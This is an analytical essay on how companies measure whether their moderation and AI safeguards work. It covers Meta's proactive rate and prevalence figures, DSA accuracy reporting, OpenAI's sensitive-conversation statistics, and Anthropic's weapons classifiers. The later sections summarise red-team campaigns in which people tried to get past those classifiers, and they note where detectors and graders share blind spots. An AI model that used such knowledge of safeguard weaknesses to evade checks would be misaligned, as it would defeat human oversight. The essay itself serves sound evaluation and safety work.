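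Purpose-built moderation models may also share weaknesses. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested a range of them and found that they were more likely to miss harmful content than to flag harmless content. On social media material, precision averaged 0.70 and recall 0.48. On material based on Instagram's rules, the models detected hate speech far better than identity misrepresentation. If a service uses one such model as its detector and another as its labeler, both may miss identity misrepresentation.

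Pinterest's metric is meant to count violations of its written policy, so the labeler doesn't count harms that the policy omits. If fraudsters adopt a scheme that the policy doesn't mention, measured violations can fall while harm rises. To notice this, a service could ask fraud experts to read some of the sampled conversations and judge the harm without using the policy.

### Blinding

Labelers should not know the detector's score, who was warned, or whether a conversation took place before or after the launch. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labeling form showed human labelers the model's verdict, which would have biased their answers toward it.

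Farahat found similar signs in the study of remote jobs and pay. When a person could see the salary while deciding whether a job was remote, the decisions followed pay about three times as closely as when the salary was hidden, though this difference was suggestive, not conclusive. Hiding information can also remove evidence that the labeler needs. Deleting every sentence that mentioned pay would have removed the information about remote work in 6% to 12% of the postings.

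To blind the labelers, an AI service would have to remove the warning from the transcripts, along with dates and group names. Some users would still reveal the warning by writing something like "I know you flagged this, but". Blinding also doesn't help when users change their wording in ways that make the text harder to judge. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) cites an audit that checked automated safety judges against 6,642 human-verified labels and found that the judges were substantially less accurate on ambiguous text and on text unlike what they had seen before. Warned users may write more of both kinds of text.

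### Human audits

People should check a random sample of the labeler's work in each group, including items it called harmless. Farahat's remote-work audit shows how much can depend on a few of those items. The language model missed 55% of the remote jobs, and in the largest group of postings it hadn't marked as remote, one posting checked by a person could represent 300.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. Dobi and colleagues compared several labelers with expert judgments in two policy areas. Using the majority vote of three trained reviewers instead of one reviewer's decision improved a combined measure of precision and recall by about three percentage points. In one of these areas, the language models differed much more, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall was 18 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6's. Switching labelers between periods could therefore produce a large apparent change in harm.

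### User reports and other outside signals

User reports can reveal harm that both the detector and the labeler miss. But prevalence at Pinterest correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, so a disagreement between the two doesn't show that either is wrong. Reports are more useful in a randomized experiment, like the one on penalties at Roblox, because users can report both groups in the same way. Even then, a warning might teach people to report more.

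### How large an error would overturn the result

If an audit is too small to measure the labeler's errors precisely, an analyst can calculate how large those errors would have to be to explain the result. *RAW* (2026), a study of refusals by deployed language models, does this for an AI judge that labels responses as refusals. The study calculates how many wrong labels would reverse each finding, then compares that with how often a second judge, WildGuard, disagrees with the first.

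Suppose the imagined service's labeler finds 800 harmful conversations in the control group and 600 in the warned group, after false positives are removed. Its recall in the control group is known to be 80%, so that group had 1,000 harmful conversations. If the warnings had no effect, the warned group would also have had 1,000, and the labeler's recall there would have to be 60%. If a human audit instead puts that recall between 70% and 85%, the warned group had between about 705 and 860 harmful conversations. Disguised wording could then explain part of the drop from 800 to 600, but not all of it.

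The audit needs human labels for this, or at least a labeler with different weaknesses, because two models that share errors will rarely disagree.

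## What platforms and AI companies report about their own safeguards

People outside a company can rarely label its traffic, so they have to judge its safeguards by the figures it publishes. For each figure, they can ask what triggered the intervention, what scored the outcome, and what result would have shown that the intervention had failed.

### Meta's proactive rate

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, regularly reports how much of the content it removes it had found before any user complained. The formula in Meta's *Proactive rate* is:

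proactive rate = items Meta found and acted on before a user report ÷ all items Meta acted on

Both numbers exclude violations that Meta never found, as the company acknowledges. Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* gives an example in which users post 2,000 hateful messages and Meta removes 100, 95 of them before anyone reports them. The proactive rate is 95%, but the detector found only 4.75% of the 2,000 messages, and 1,900 stay up. The other rows below are variations on that example.

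| | Detector found first | Removed after a report | Left up | Proactive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissane's example | 95 | 5 | 1,900 | 95% |
| Users report less | 95 | 1 | 1,904 | 99% |
| Users report less, detector gets worse | 48 | 1 | 1,951 | 98% |
| Users report more | 95 | 95 | 1,810 | 50% |

The rate is lowest in the last row, where Meta removes the most hateful messages. The detector finds about half as many messages in the third row as in Kissane's example, but the rate is higher.

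Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, an extract from a 2021 Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that two years earlier Facebook had cut the time its reviewers spent on users' hate speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. In the company's public statistics, this made its detection technology look more successful than it was.

The proactive rate also depends on how reports are counted. Meta used to count comments under a reported post as reported too. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* explains that the company dropped this rule in 2023, and the proactive rate rose for several kinds of violation.

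Meta's proactive rate is the share of the content it acts on that it found before users reported it. The rate falls if users report more of that content first, but it excludes harm that neither Meta nor its users catch. Hardly anyone reports private conversations with a chatbot, so the rate for those would be close to 100% even if the detector missed nearly everything.

### Estimates from inside the company

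Facebook removed 13.6 million items for violence and incitement in the third quarter of 2021 and found 96.7% of them before users reported them, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Third Quarter 2021* (2021). Earlier that year, a team at the company had estimated that Facebook acted on about 0.6% of such content. If that estimate still held in the third quarter, the 13.6 million removals came from about 2.3 billion violating items.

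The public knows of this estimate because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, secretly copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research. CBS News' *Whistleblower*, an interview with Haugen, quotes the same study's estimate for hate speech, as little as 3% to 5%. Another internal document, quoted in CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*, put deletions at less than 5% of all hate speech and called even that optimistic. In 2019 a senior engineer had estimated about 2%.

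CBS News quotes the 2% as a share of the hate speech on the platform, while Fox Business describes it as a share of the views that hate speech received. Kissane points out that the disclosed documents are necessarily ones that contradict Meta's public statements, and that much of their context is missing. Still, several internal estimates put the share in the low single digits.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told Congress that the company removes 94% of the hate speech it finds, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported. It is easy to overlook that this figure excludes hate speech the company doesn't find. Kissane collects news stories that misreported Meta's proactive rate as meaning that algorithms caught about 95% of all hate speech on Facebook.

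### Meta's reply

Rosen (2021), Facebook's vice president of integrity, responded in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*. Rosen agreed that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and argued that the most important measure is the prevalence of hate speech, which had fallen by almost half in three quarters, to about 5 in every 10,000 views. Rosen also objected to judging Facebook by deletions alone. When its systems suspect hate speech but aren't confident enough to delete a post, they can show it to fewer people. Deleting posts at lower confidence would remove more posts by people who describe or condemn the abuse they have received.

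Rosen was right that prevalence is the better measure. Meta estimates it from samples of views, which can include posts that the detector missed, so the figure can rise if moderation gets worse.

But a fall in prevalence doesn't show what caused it. Rosen credited a significant part of the drop to better AI systems but offered no comparison group. The starting quarter was the summer of 2020, during a US presidential campaign, when hate speech may have been unusually common. If Facebook was deleting less than 5% of hateful posts, deletion alone could hardly have halved views of hate speech, unless the deleted posts would have been exceptionally popular. Most of the fall must then have come from showing suspect posts to fewer people, as Rosen's argument implies, or from events outside the company.

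Meta also hired the accounting firm EY to audit its metrics. According to Meta's *Integrity and Transparency Reports, Third Quarter 2022* (2022), EY concluded that the company had calculated them fairly. However, a company can calculate its proactive rate correctly and still leave most hate speech up.

### Prevalence in 2026

In its recent reports, Meta explains several changes in prevalence. The figures for late 2025 come from its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), and those for the first half of 2026 come from its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

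| Content | Period | Change in prevalence | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent and graphic, Facebook | Late 2025 | 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to its detection technology |
| Nudity and sexual activity, Instagram | Late 2025 | 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% | Reviewer training and workflows changed how samples are labeled |
| Nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | First half of 2026 | 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% | Language models closed gaps in enforcement |
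| Violent and graphic, Facebook | First half of 2026 | 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Meta attributes both falls to its own systems but doesn't attribute either rise to a failure of those systems. Each explanation may be correct. In early 2026, violent content rose by 0.05 percentage points on both Facebook and Instagram, which is consistent with an outside cause. But the rise on Facebook also returned violent content to roughly its level before the detection changes, so the earlier fall could have been an ordinary fluctuation. Meta's holdouts could help distinguish between these possibilities, but Meta cites no holdout results for any of the four changes.

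The Instagram row shows how much measured prevalence depends on the labelers. Changes in their training and workflow apparently raised it by about half, with no increase in actual nudity. The drop on Facebook, which Meta credits to language models, is about the same size in percentage points.

In March 2026 Meta announced that it was starting to use AI to measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. In the next report, it credited language models with the fall in the prevalence of nudity. If a related model also labeled the samples used to measure prevalence, it would tend to miss the same posts as the enforcement model, and part of the reported fall could come from posts that both models missed. Meta does not state in the report's overview which samples AI labeled or how people checked the labels.

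Human reviewers could provide an independent check on the classifier, but Meta is relying on them less. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI already does half of the company's content review.

### Mistakes, removals and success stories

Since 2025 Meta has also published its enforcement precision, the share of removals that were correct. In the first half of 2026 it averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so around one removal in eleven or twelve was a mistake. These figures are useful for assessing the harm to users.

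Precision can improve when a company removes less, because a company that removes only the most blatant posts will make few wrongful removals but miss many violations. Social Media Today made this point about an earlier report, in which Meta's proactive detection of bullying and harassment had dropped by 20%.

Meta has also presented its mistakes as less than 0.1% of everything people post. This figure is much lower than one in eleven because it is a share of all posts rather than of removals. People post hundreds of billions of items a quarter. If the total were 200 billion, 0.1% would be 200 million wrongful removals.

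The number of removals is even harder to interpret. Facebook took action on 22.1 million pieces of hate speech in one quarter of 2020. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* puts the figure at 3.4 million after Meta limited its proactive searches to the most serious violations. This 85% drop is almost useless for estimating how much hate speech people saw.

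Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) gives three early results for the company's newer AI systems:

- One system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. This shows that the earlier review missed scams, but not how many the new system misses.
- AI caught more than twice as much sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta compares its systems with its most experienced reviewers before deployment, but it gives no estimate of how much solicitation both of them missed.
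- User reports of accounts impersonating well-known people fell by 80%.

The fall in impersonation reports is the best evidence of the three, because the detector doesn't decide what users report, and reports could have risen. But it is still a comparison over time, and reports can also fall because a company has made changes that discourage reporting, as happened at Facebook.

### "Accuracy" under the Digital Services Act

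The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia argue in *Operationalizing Content Moderation “Accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* that this leaves open which metric to use, which data to test on, and whose judgments count as correct, so a platform could choose whatever makes it look best.

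Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is nearly useless for judging how well a detector catches rare harms. In the imagined week, the detector correctly classifies 800 harmful conversations and 998,500 harmless ones, an accuracy of 99.93%. If it caught only 400 harmful conversations, its accuracy would still be 99.89%, and a detector that never flagged anything would score 99.90%.

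The choice of reference labels matters just as much. Suppose the service counts a flag as an error only if the user appeals and wins, and 50 of the 500 wrongly flagged users do. It would report an error rate of 4% (50 of 1,300 flags), although 38% of its flags are wrong. The 200 harmful conversations it missed would never count as errors, because users appeal only when they are flagged.

Wei and colleagues recommend precision and recall, partly on legal grounds. A false positive interferes with someone's freedom of expression, while a missed case leaves illegal content such as hate speech in place, so regulators need both measures. The researchers accept that estimating recall from a plain random sample would burden companies too much, but they show in simulations that sampling by classifier score makes it practical. In a case study of Reddit, they also found that the law's wording allows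 several definitions of recall.

The European Commission has required platforms to use common reporting templates since July 2025 (*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835*, 2024), and the largest platforms had to publish their first reports on them by the end of February 2026. The templates include a section for indicators of accuracy. An earlier draft asked only for an "accuracy rate" and an "error rate", which Wei and colleagues considered too vague. Even with identical templates, if one platform tests its detector against successful appeals and another uses random samples, their figures will not be comparable.

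### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, to respond better to people in distress. Later that month OpenAI published two estimates of how far undesired responses had fallen, one from real traffic and one from clinicians who rated responses in difficult conversations.

| | Fall in real traffic, against GPT-5 of August 15 | Fall in clinicians' ratings, against GPT-4o |
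|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% (n = 677) |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% (n = 630) |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 42% (n = 507) |

The columns have different baselines, so the gap between them can't show how much OpenAI's own scoring exaggerates the improvement. For severe symptoms, the 65% reduction is relative to the August version of GPT-5, while the 39% reduction is relative to GPT-4o, an older model. The two figures would be consistent if, on the same conversations, the August version had given undesired responses 1.7 times as often as GPT-4o. If the August version was better than GPT-4o, a common baseline would widen the gap.

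The conversations also differ. OpenAI chose hard cases for its tests because they were likely to produce bad responses, and an update may fix most ordinary failures but fewer of the hard ones.

Disagreement among the clinicians could also make their figures understate the improvement, since random rating errors shrink measured differences. The samples aren't large either. OpenAI published neither the underlying rates nor any intervals, but if the 677 responses came equally from the two models and clinicians objected to 40% of GPT-4o's, the 95% interval for the 39% fall would run from about 23% to just over 50%.

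To measure how much its scoring exaggerates the improvement, OpenAI would need clinicians and the production scorer to rate the same random sample of responses from the August and October models.

### What scored the real traffic

OpenAI doesn't say what that production scorer was. In a footnote, it mentions conversations "flagged by our system" and says it accepts some false positives to get useful recall. An automated system therefore probably found the sensitive conversations, but the same system, another model or a person could have judged ChatGPT's responses.

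OpenAI had begun to route sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. If the same detector chose which conversations to reroute and which to measure, someone whose distress it missed would not be moved to a safer model or counted in the figures. OpenAI may well have used separate systems, but readers can't tell whether it did.

For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI attributes the 65% fall to both the improved model and "additional safeguards", so even a perfect measurement of the fall would not show how much the model contributed. OpenAI also doesn't state whether it compared the models' responses to the same conversations or compared traffic from two periods, when different people may have asked different things.

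For the production figure, OpenAI identified undesired responses using the same taxonomies it had used to train the model. A good score therefore shows that the training worked as intended, but not that users are better off. The figure could still have shown failure, since undesired responses could have become more common.

The clinicians are a partial check because they may disagree with the taxonomies, but clinicians from the same network had helped to review OpenAI's definitions and write ideal responses. OpenAI doesn't say whether the raters were among those who helped, or whether they knew which model had produced each response.

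### Tests built around earlier failures

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the automated tests, in which language models grade each response on whether it contains content that OpenAI's policies disallow. The table gives the share of responses that passed.

| Test | August version | October version | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health (new test) | 27.3% | 92.6% | 90% |
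| Emotional reliance (new test) | 50.7% | 97.6% | 95% |
| Self-harm intent (older test) | 87.4% | 93.3% | 47% |
| Self-harm instructions (older test) | 80.5% | 89.0% | 44% |

The two new tests show by far the largest improvements. OpenAI had concentrated on those areas, so large gains are plausible. But it also built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which is a form of selection. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of conversations, but on different ones. On a test made from the first model's failures, the first model would score near zero and the second near 100%, although neither is better overall.

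OpenAI warns that the error rates in these tests don't represent ordinary traffic, and the same caution should apply to the percentage improvements. The tests can at least record a decline, as when the pass rate for extremism fell from 93.3% to 92.5%.

OpenAI's next major update on the subject, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), describes safety summaries, which are short notes that a model writes about worrying signs in earlier conversations so that ChatGPT can take them into account later. In internal tests designed to resemble high-risk situations, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The update contains no estimate from real traffic, and OpenAI doesn't name the graders.

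These percentages measure increases in safe responses, so they aren't comparable with those from October 2025, which measured decreases in bad ones. A 50% increase in safe responses could mean a rise from 20% to 30% of the total, which would reduce unsafe responses by only an eighth, or from 60% to 90%, which would reduce them by three quarters. A reader can't tell which is closer without knowing the starting level.

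OpenAI also scored the summaries, which averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality in more than 4,000 evaluations. Such scores can show that the summaries are good, but not how often the system failed to write one when it should have.

### Anthropic's classifiers against weapons misuse

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier scores each exchange, and the system refuses to continue if the score is high enough.

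To test the system, Anthropic paid people to try to get past it and obtain answers to eight dangerous questions. Language models, not the classifier, graded the results. They wrote a list of criteria for each question and checked how many each answer met. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced harmful answers to more than five of the questions.

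| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Real traffic it would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Single new classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

This test could clearly have shown failure, and the separate grading avoids the circularity of a classifier judging its own misses. The graders may still share some of the classifier's blind spots, since classifiers of this kind are themselves adapted from language models.

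The production version's advantage is less certain than the rates suggest. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and the chance of finding one or none would have been about 12%, even if the attempts were independent.

The result also depends on who is trying to get past the safeguards. No participant in the paid program found one method that got detailed answers to all eight questions from the two-stage version, but experts working outside the program found such methods with substantial effort.

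In another of the paper's tests, the classifier does help determine the outcome. Cunningham and colleagues replayed about 7,000 recorded exchanges and counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point. They acknowledge that this may underestimate how often attacks succeed, presumably because a model can reveal something harmful before the classifier flags the exchange.

### What a refusal rate shows

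Anthropic measured the production version's 0.05% flag rate in a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers scored a month of real traffic without acting on the result. The figure is good evidence about the burden on users, because even if every flag had been a mistake, the system would have wrongly refused only about one request in 2,000.

The refusal rate isn't evidence about harm. Out of a million requests, the system would refuse 500, and that rate is the same whether 5 or all 500 of those were attempts to build a weapon, and whether the system missed another 5 attempts or another 5,000. A classifier that never flagged anything would have a refusal rate of zero. To estimate how many attempts the system catches and misses, Anthropic could have experts label the flagged requests and a sample of the unflagged ones, weighted toward those the classifier scored higher.

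The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues emphasize a fall from 0.38%, the rate an earlier paper reported for an earlier system, but their own table lists 0.073% for the previous generation. The production version also refuses slightly more traffic than the two intermediate versions.

### From test results to harm averted

Neither the red-team results nor the refusal rate gives the amount of harm that the classifiers prevented. A rough formula for that would be:

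harm averted = serious attempts × share that the safeguard stops × chance that a stopped attempt would otherwise have caused harm × severity of that harm

Red-teaming provides evidence about the second factor, but only for the people who took part. Paid testers work under a program's rules and incentives, while a real attacker may have less skill, more time or access to another AI model. The number of serious attempts can also change after launch, because some people will give up when they hear about the safeguard and others will share ways around it.

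The UK's AI Security Institute has tried to connect the test results to the rest of the formula. Its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduces a worked example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The full paper, *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse* by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, describes a hypothetical developer that first uses red-teaming to estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. The developer then combines this estimate in an "uplift model" with evidence about what the AI can do and assumptions about who might misuse it. The model calculates how many of those people the extra effort would deter and how much risk remains.

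The developer also keeps testing after launch, for example by paying a bounty to anyone who finds a way around the safeguards. If the estimated risk rises above a level the developer has set, the developer has to strengthen the safeguards or change how it offers the model. This level defines failure before the results arrive, and most of the published figures lack such a definition.

A risk estimate based on red-teaming depends on assumptions about how long attackers will persist, so it doesn't measure actual harm. Suppose red-teamers need 30 hours on average to get past a safeguard, and 100 people a year want to misuse the model. If 90% of them would give up before 30 hours, 10 remain. If only half would give up, 50 remain. The red-team result is the same in both cases, so evidence about real attackers is needed to show which assumption is closer to the truth.
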